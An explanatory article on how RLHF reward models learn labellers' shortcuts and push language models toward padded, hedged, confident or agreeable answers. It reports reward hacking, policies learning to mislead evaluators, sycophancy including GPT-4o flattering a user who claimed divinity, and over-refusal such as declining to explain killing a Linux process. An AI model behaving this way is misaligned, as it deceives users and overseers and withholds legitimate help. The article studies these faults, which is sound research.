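# How reward models overfit to their evaluators' preferences and push language models toward shallow answers

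## How a reward model is trained and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These people, called labellers, compare answers and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a numerical score. Further training then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this role, so that its answers score higher.

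The method caught on because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and because it worked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which OpenAI trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Developers have since added rewards for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. The learned score still matters because many requests to chatbots have no such check.

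A reward model can also learn its labellers' tastes and shortcuts instead of what makes an answer useful. The policy then drifts toward answers that score well but have little substance. People often call this "overfitting to evaluators", but the phrase covers several faults with different causes and fixes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of where the score comes from.

### From choices to scores

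Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the language model on answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions. They keep a frozen copy from this stage, called the reference model, for later use. Then they collect comparisons of answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 preference pairs, each with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

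Liu and colleagues reproduce a real pair from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. Someone asked several models who the South African president was. The rejected answer reads, in full, "Jacob Zuma". The chosen one names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking the latest sources. The person probably chose it because it is correct and the other is out of date, but it is also many times longer and ends on a hedge. The label records only which answer won, so this pair by itself supports "prefer correct answers", "prefer long answers" and "prefer answers that hedge" equally well.

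The reward model normally starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. It doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

What ties the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

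P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the probability is 0.62 and the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.38 and the loss about 0.97. Each training step nudges the chosen score up and the rejected score down, and the nudge is larger when the chosen score is lower relative to the rejected one.

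The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer changes no probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero.) Training also turns a slight preference among labellers into a fixed bonus. If they pick the more hedged of two otherwise equal answers 62 times in 100, the loss is lowest when hedging adds half a point to the score. A preference that slight would be hard to notice in a handful of labels.

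Comparisons also don't record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example. One kind of output is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10 when the evaluator recognises its value, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worth 0 otherwise. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits those comparisons will score it lower. The example is abstract, but if the outputs were chatbot answers, a safe answer that nobody minds would beat a specific answer that some people would have found far more useful.

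### Training against the scores

With the reward model fixed, the policy answers a stream of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

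The first term rewards the policy for answers that the reward model scores highly. The second, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 that answer's reward drops by 0.3.

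*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses this set-up to train summarisers and gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, according to Casper and colleagues, language models under reinforcement learning often produce nonsense that happens to score well. But the penalty increases with distance from the reference model even when the move is an improvement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still describes the same stages as the standard pipeline.

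A developer can use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This also optimises against the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that both best-of-n and reinforcement learning can keep raising the score after real quality starts to fall.

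Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy for the KL-penalised objective determines the underlying reward, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With this score in the Bradley-Terry loss, ordinary gradient descent on the preference pairs trains the policy directly. Because the score still includes the comparison with the reference model, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit. DPO still learns from the same preference pairs, so it picks up any preference the labellers had for hedged answers. Zhong, Shen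 and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that implicit reward models of this kind generally judge answers less well than explicit ones.

### Bad labels, a bad fit, and a policy that exploits both

In statistics, overfitting means that a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. In the chapter *Over Optimization* of his book on RLHF, Lambert contrasts this with overoptimisation, in which the policy earns more reward on both new and old prompts, but the reward becomes a worse measure of what users want. "Overfitting to evaluators" can mean either of these, or it can mean that the labels were inaccurate before training began.

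Labels misrepresent quality whenever people choose the worse answer. In an early OpenAI summarisation project, the policy wrote summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. This got labellers to agree with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. As far as anyone could measure, the mismatch was fixed, but the researchers' opinion is itself only a proxy for what readers need.

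In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show that a reward can match evaluators' judgements closely and still do little to make answers more correct. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the reward used in training. For a programming task, they watched how people check code and found that they mostly write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts. It therefore imitated the evaluators nearly as well as another evaluator would. Training on it raised human approval by 14.3 points but barely changed correctness. The reward was a hand-built rule, not a trained reward model, but the same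 pattern appeared on reading-comprehension questions with reward models trained on human judgements.

A reward model can also fit badly, misjudging answers outside its training set even when the labels are fine. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass over the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this. To check whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular people, they also split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on the others, while two training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The accuracy gap was small, at least among contractors whom one company had recruited and instructed.

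A reward model can achieve this kind of accuracy for the wrong reasons. Many different scoring rules fit the same set of pairs, as the South African example suggests, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a known limitation that current approaches often learn correlates of human feedback rather than its causes. When better answers tend to be longer, a rule that rewards length predicts the labels well.

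Length stops predicting better answers once the policy learns to write long answers because they score well. This is exploitation, the third way a reward model can go wrong, and it happens only when a policy is optimised against the reward model. The preference pairs come mostly from answers that earlier versions of the policy wrote. Training moves the policy toward other answers, on which the reward model has had little correction, and it moves the policy furthest toward those whose scores are too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Lambert mentions policies that learned to repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model.

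Some mistakes in the score do no harm, so a reward model with fewer mistakes is not always the better one to train against. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on true reward during training, and finds that this effect depends on the starting policy and on which answers become more likely as training proceeds. An overrated answer that the policy would never produce does little harm. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, measures of reward-model accuracy that take this into account typically predicted the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did.

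One way to find out why a padded answer scored well is to show it to the original labellers alongside a concise version. If they prefer the padded one and a careful expert with plenty of time does not, the labels are at fault. If they prefer the concise one, the reward model has mispredicted their preference. If the reward model ranks such pairs correctly among the old policy's answers but not among the new policy's, training has exploited an error in the reward model. Each fault needs a different fix. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same hurried people would help the reward model predict their choices, but the policy would then learn their hasty judgments more closely.

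### What counts as a noninformative response

A noninformative response gives the reader little or nothing they can use, whatever its length or tone. For example, someone could ask, "My bread dough hasn't risen after two hours. Can I save it?" A useful reply might be: "Probably. Put it somewhere warmer and give it another hour. If nothing happens the yeast is dead, so knead in fresh yeast dissolved in warm water." The invented replies below fail in different ways.

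| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Padded | "Dough that doesn't rise is a common issue in baking. Rising is an important stage, because it is when the dough rises. There are several things to know about this stage, and understanding them matters. A warmer spot may help." |
| Vague | "Possibly. It depends on a number of factors, including your ingredients and conditions, so adjust things as needed." |
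| Evasive | "I'm not able to advise on food preparation. Please consult a qualified baker." |
| Flattering | "Great question! Noticing this at two hours shows real instinct. Trust yourself, you're clearly a natural." |
| Generic | "Baking takes patience. Check your recipe, use good ingredients, and don't be afraid to try again." |

The padded reply ends with one useful remark, after three sentences that add nothing. The vague reply is an attempt at an answer that makes no definite claim, while the evasive reply is a refusal to answer. The generic reply would apply equally well to a sunken cake. Real answers often combine these faults, and a vague answer with a flattering opening is probably as common as either fault alone.

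Some requests should be refused, and saying "I don't know" is better than confidently making up an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, as the instruction asked. An empty answer is a fault when a useful one was available and appropriate. The same team listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes.

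Later models provide clearer examples. Lambert reproduces a 2023 chat in which a model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process on the grounds that harming processes is unethical, and an April 2025 chat in which GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be a god that this was "incredibly powerful". He warns against blaming RLHF alone for the refusals, because developers' guidelines for the training data also set how cautious a model should be. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that take images as well as text can refuse harmless or ambiguous requests, or settle on a template that earns reward whatever the input. In one of its experiments on chart questions, where the reward depended only on the answer's format, reward went up 4.7 times and accuracy 1.1 times.

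## Whose preferences the reward model learns

The labels used to train a reward model come from particular people, sometimes very few, though people who write about RLHF usually say that the model learns "human preferences".

### A few people can supply most of the labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected preferences for one of its early assistants. It hired US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers from Upwork. The workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two possible replies. In a separate set of conversations, meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The researchers vetted only the most prolific workers, and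 roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

The finished dataset had about 162,000 comparisons. If the 80% figure held throughout, those 20 people made an average of about 6,500 choices each. The pool changed during the project, so the real number could be quite different.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They chose whom to keep by spot-checking the workers' writing, reasoning that people who have interesting conversations with a model are probably good judges of its replies, and didn't filter anyone on the quality of their labels. The workers' choices matched the researchers' own about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor (guessing would give 50%). On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. So pooling thousands of choices can average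 out some individual errors, but not a preference that most of the prolific workers share.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people compare answers that differ only in whether they use a bulleted list. Twenty of them supply 80% of the labels and choose the list 65% of the time. The other 80 people supply the remaining 20% and choose it 45% of the time. The share of labels that favour lists is

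0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61%,

and the Bradley-Terry model turns this into a bonus for lists of ln(0.61 / 0.39), or about +0.45. If every person counted equally, the share would be

0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 45% = 49%,

which gives about −0.04. The reward model learns a clear liking for lists from a group that, person for person, is very slightly against them.

Nobody in this example labelled carelessly, and the reward model fits its data perfectly. Testing it on held-out labels from the same collection wouldn't expose the problem, because the same 20 people would dominate the test. A developer who knows who supplied each label can restore the 49% by giving each label a weight of one divided by the number of labels that person supplied. But then someone who labelled ten pairs in a hurry has as much influence as someone who labelled thousands with care.

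### InstructGPT's labellers, and a test on unfamiliar ones

OpenAI screened its labellers much more heavily. It hired the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly on how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a rough cut-off of 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

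Because of this screening, the reward model also learned some of the researchers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they also wrote the labelling instructions and decided the edge cases. They suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what is known.

Even so, labellers in the training group agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Careful recruitment doesn't seem to raise agreement much. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited 16 native English speakers with university degrees who had each judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task.

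An agreement rate of about 73% could come from labellers' mistakes or from real differences in taste. If every pair has a better answer and each labeller picks it 84% of the time, two labellers agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs. More labels per pair would then average out the mistakes, and an ideal reward model could predict 84% of individual choices. The rate would also be 73% if labellers all agreed on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54% because their tastes differ. More labels would not remove that split, and no reward model that ignores who is choosing could predict more than 73% of choices.

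Several people have to label the same pair to show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from real differences in preference. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeller because of cost. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries provides some evidence, because Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons to take the majority view of three labellers. This raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least part of the disagreement in that work came from mistakes.

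The five-group experiment described earlier is the most direct test of whether a reward model overfits to its labellers. Each group took a turn as the unfamiliar one, and the reward models' accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 72.4% on familiar labellers to 69.6% on unfamiliar ones. Since guessing would get 50%, the models kept seven eighths of their advantage over chance.

To check the trained policies too, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate set of labellers from the same vendors, this time without screening, to compare the models' answers. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the training labellers did. The researchers conclude that their models were not simply overfitting to the people who supplied the training data.

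For people like those in the pool, this seems right. It is also the best evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that a reward model memorises individuals' quirks and is useless for anyone else. However, the five-group test could not detect a taste that all the groups shared, and all five had the same vendors, instructions and screening.

The average gap can also be small when the gap on particular pairs is large. In the invented example of people who like lists, suppose the reward model always scores the list higher when a list is the only real difference. It will agree with people who share the taste 65% of the time and with those who don't 45% of the time, a gap of 20 points. If one pair in ten is like this and the rest have no gap, the overall gap is two points, smaller than Ouyang and colleagues measured, but the policy can still put a list in every answer.

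### What one score does to disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of answers on which labellers had disagreed, starting with 100 pairs from each of two datasets, and sorted the disagreements by cause. One cause was length. Earlier work had found that labellers as a whole lean toward longer answers, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. They also disagreed about formatting, matters of personal taste, and refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

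A reward model that gives each answer one score cannot represent disagreement between people. If 60% of people always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one, the gap in scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same if everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the short answer 60% of the time. In either case, a policy that maximises the score gives everybody the short answer. This is harmless if everyone is nearly indifferent, but if people always want the same kind of answer, 40% of them never get the one they want.

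In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured how well a widely used reward model tracks divided opinion. They asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs of answers from six datasets. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on questions with several acceptable answers.

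They then tried to teach the reward model which pairs are contested. They had a language model, Llama 3, vote ten times on each training pair, and trained the reward model to produce a larger score gap when the vote was more lopsided. The loss subtracted 0.8 from the gap if nine of the ten votes went the same way, and nothing if the vote was evenly split. This raised the correlation on questions with several good answers from 0.57 to 0.63 and barely changed it on other questions. The improvement is modest, and both the votes and the human estimates are proxies for the preferences of a real population. Still, the result suggests that some of the reward model's errors on contested pairs come from how it is trained, and that developers could partly fix this without collecting new labels.

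With more than two kinds of answer, a single score can reverse a majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others on average.

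To see how that can favour bland answers, imagine that someone asks why their laptop is slow, without saying what kind it is. One answer gives exact steps for Windows, another gives general advice, and a third is a vague remark. Of the labellers, 60% use Windows. They like the Windows steps best, then the general advice, then the vague remark. The other 40% have no use for the Windows steps, so they like the general advice best, then the vague remark, then the steps. The answers beat each other at these rates:

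| Answer | Against Windows steps | Against general advice | Against vague remark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows steps | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| General advice | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague remark | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the Windows steps to the general advice, but the general advice has the higher average. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives the general advice a score about 0.3 above the Windows steps. The reward model therefore predicts that the general advice would beat the Windows steps in 58% of comparisons, when it actually wins 40%. Even though all the labels are honest and every labeller knows what they want, training would push the policy toward the general advice. If the prompt had said which computer the person owned, the reward model could have learned a separate ranking for each group.

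The vague remark changes which answer wins, even though nobody likes it best. If the labellers had compared only the other two answers, the Windows steps would have come out ahead. The Bradley-Terry model and its extensions to longer lists rule this out by assuming that the odds of choosing one answer over another stay the same whatever other answers are on offer. Economists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

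Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show a related failure when people pick one favourite from a longer list. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer only that he didn't, while GPT-4 tended to add who he was. The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers, telling it to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in 70%. They then trained a small reward model on 800 of these choices.

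When each choice was between one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the reward model correctly scored GPT-4 higher, matching the simulated labellers about 70% of the time. When each choice was between one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it tended to score GPT-3.5 higher, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%. The labellers' preferences were the same in both cases, but the 70% who wanted an informative answer were now split among three similar options, so each of those won only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single concise answer. A model that assumes IIA therefore scores the concise answer higher, by ln(30 / 23.3), or about 0.25.

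The failure doesn't apply to most standard reward models, which learn from pairs. Developers who collect longer rankings can break them into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But picking one option from several is a natural way to gather feedback from a product. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests replies to customer-service staff, who use one and ignore the rest. In such a system, the more often the policy produces the popular kind of answer, the more those answers compete with each other and the worse each one appears. The experiment used simulated labellers and shows results for only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report that other prompts behaved similarly.

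In that experiment, the error favoured short answers. Xu and colleagues also analyse inclusive learning, a method meant to give each taste its fair share of the output instead of always siding with the majority. Its error favours long answers, even with pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be put in 10 ways and 40% prefer one that can be put in 100 ways. In their simplified model, the majority's idea gets only 13% of the output, because the method counts phrasings as separate options. Longer answers have more possible phrasings, so they expect the method to drift toward length, though they derive this mathematically and don't test it on a full-sized language model.

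### Did labellers teach chatbots to say "delve"?

The taste of a small group of evaluators might show up in a model's word choice. After the release of ChatGPT, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. One popular explanation was that labellers had rewarded these words because they came from countries where the words are ordinary in formal English.

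In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward examined whether human feedback is responsible. They identified 21 words whose rise in abstracts was probably due to language models, and found no evidence that the models' architecture, the choice of algorithm or the training text explained the rise. Their comparison of models was consistent with RLHF playing a role. The results of an online experiment were less clear, because participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

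Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), makes a stronger case. They looked for words that Meta's Llama might have come to favour through training on feedback. They then imitated the labelling task with their own participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some such words.

This shows that people's choices can produce the effect, which makes human feedback a plausible cause but doesn't establish that it was the cause in any particular chatbot. The participants weren't the people who labelled Meta's data, and companies rarely publish their labels. Chat models also usually learn from example answers before they learn from comparisons, and those examples could introduce the same words. The claim that one group of labellers passed on its own dialect has even weaker support, because testing it would require knowing which labellers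 chose which answers.

### Broader panels and personal scores

The obvious response to a narrow pool is to recruit more widely. PRISM, which includes the question about the South African president, contains conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries and a survey of what each of them wants from a chatbot. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, which has nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. They also found that people's preferences vary much more than current models' answers do. A labeller with unusual tastes may therefore see several similar answers and be unable to express what they want, so the team deliberately generated answers that differed from each other.

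Datasets like these would help with the list example, where too few people had most of the say. They help less with disagreement, because a reward model with a single score still averages over everyone on the panel. A fairer average could be even blander if the wider panel has less in common.

As an alternative, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, which distinguishes an answer everyone finds acceptable from one that half the labellers love and half hate. In their experiments, ranking answers by the low end of that distribution made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This caution makes sense when the worry is harm, but on ordinary questions it would penalise any answer that some readers dislike. In the laptop example, it would again favour the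 general advice.

Another option is to give the reward model information about the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented users. Their values were based on real responses to the World Values Survey, and each user also had preferences about length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. A reward model or AI judge had to pick which of two answers a given user would prefer. With no information about the user, the best performer was right 42% of the time. With the full profile of around 200 statements about values, it reached about 75%. With only the statements that mattered for the question, accuracy was above 99%.

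That last figure partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had been perfect under those conditions. Still, the drop from 99% to 75% suggests that the models can apply a preference once someone points it out but have difficulty working out which facts about a person are relevant. Without a profile, the reward models leaned toward secular values and wordy, confident language.

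Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) find a similar difficulty with more realistic material in *Personalized RewardBench*. They started from 2,830 questions with a record of what each user wanted the answer to cover, then generated one answer that met those wishes and another that avoided them. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. Reward models designed for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, although they normally learn from several choices per user and here had only one question for each.

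The main results come from models that saw no user profile, so the 75.94% doesn't really measure personalisation. Some of it may reflect ordinary quality. Human raters scored the preferred answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55, so an evaluator that knew nothing about the user could often guess right. Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a short list of things the user probably wanted. Like the results from Ghate and colleagues, this suggests that the hard part is extracting the relevant preferences.

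If these problems were solved, a personal reward model could flatter people more effectively than a shared one. Suppose half the labellers prefer answers to a political question that agree with the left, and half prefer answers that agree with the right. These preferences cancel out in a shared reward model, so it rewards neither side. But a policy trained on one user's personal reward model learns to agree with that user.

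The benchmark from Ghate and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. In most of its pairs, the correct choice is defined as the answer whose stance matches the user's values. That may be reasonable for a question about how much family should matter, but one of the survey items behind the profiles, "Immigrants increase crime rates", is a factual claim. A reward model that does well on such an item has learned to tell people what they already believe.

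Developers could personalize the score only for matters such as length and reading level, and use a shared score for accuracy. In the laptop example, the only personal information the reward model needs is which computer the person has, and using it does not encourage flattery. Other preferences are harder to classify. Ghate and colleagues count confidence as style, but if the score were personalized for confidence, a user who likes confident answers would get them even where the evidence is mixed.

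## Why labellers reward answers that look good

Even labellers who agree on what they want can reward a poor answer, because some qualities are much quicker to judge than others.

### What a labeller can judge in a minute

A typical labeller reads a prompt, often on a subject they know little about, and picks one of two fluent answers before moving on to the next pair. Within a minute they can tell which answer sounds more confident, which covers more of the question, and whether either contradicts the person who asked. Checking whether a date is right or a program works takes longer, and the instructions may not require it.

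When labellers are paid per task, checking answers carefully can lower their hourly pay. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate the overall quality of two answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent less than about 83 seconds on each pair, including the time to read the prompt, which was sometimes a news article. A worker who spent five minutes on each pair would have earned £3.60 an hour.

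In a hypothetical example, labellers compare a confident wrong answer with a tentative right one. They check the facts in 20% of these comparisons and then choose correctly. In the other 80% they go by tone, and pick the confident answer 70% of the time. The wrong answer wins 56% of the comparisons (0.8 × 70%), so the Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.24 above the right one. If labellers checked 30% of the comparisons instead, the wrong answer would win 49% and score slightly lower than the right one. A little more checking can therefore reverse which answer scores higher, provided that labellers can find out the truth when they look.

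### Copying was easy to approve

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the early OpenAI summaries that labellers liked but researchers didn't. The team trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four summaries at a time, and the main models learned from 60,000 labels.

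The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit posts, although it also learned to skip greetings and other preambles. When three labellers voted on each comparison, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. A baseline that pasted in the first three sentences of the source beat the trained policy 60% of the time on news and 55% on Reddit.

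The labellers were right, up to a point, to prefer copying. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the policy's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries contained only claims that the source supported. For a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the figures were 19 and 8, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

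Labellers also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because it was quick. A labeller can confirm a copied sentence at a glance but has to compare a paraphrase with the article. The researchers were slow to notice poor labelling. They fed new labels into training continuously, so by the time they identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

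### Confident answers hide their errors

Copying at least kept the summaries truthful, whereas a confident tone does nothing to make an answer accurate. Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects judgement by having several language models write answers under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found, and the researchers marked a subset of 300 answers themselves. The percentages below are the shares of answers marked as factually wrong.

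| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers marked the authoritative answers as wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked them as wrong less than a third as often as the cautious ones. The crowdworkers flagged more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but only about one eleventh as many authoritative answers. The researchers' marks aren't a perfect standard, since they knew what they were studying, and the cautious answers were often shorter and so had fewer claims to get wrong. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap.

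Errors that people noticed also had surprisingly little effect on ratings. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

Labellers may reward answers that look good partly because they form a general impression first and then look for faults that fit it. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The same habit could lead labellers to miss faults in an answer that makes a good first impression.

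More assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This hints that such training makes models more assertive, but the models differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to training.

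### Agreeing with the person who asked

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the features of answers that predict people's choices. Sycophancy here means seeking approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, where about 20 people supplied most of the labels. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the human choice from those comparisons.

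A model that predicted labellers' choices from features of the answers was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, but GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful and may have missed some of the same errors as the labellers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, equivalent to adding about 0.24 to its reward. Labellers therefore favoured agreement moderately, as one of several preferences.

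Anthropic's method of gathering this data probably encouraged labellers to reward agreement. The labellers were chatting with the model themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user agreed with what the labeller had just typed. Labellers who judge strangers' conversations have less reason to care whether an answer agrees with the user, so the preferences that Sharma and colleagues found may not hold for datasets built that way.

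Their second experiment took this personal stake away. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed, and the researchers had made it as persuasive as they could by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. (The measure of difficulty was how plausible Claude 2 found the false claim.)

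The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from human choices, and it showed the same weakness. When the correction came with no explanation, the reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. People reasonably prefer an explanation to a bare "that's wrong", so the 95% is less damning than it looks, but the reward model still scored detailed falsehoods above short true statements.

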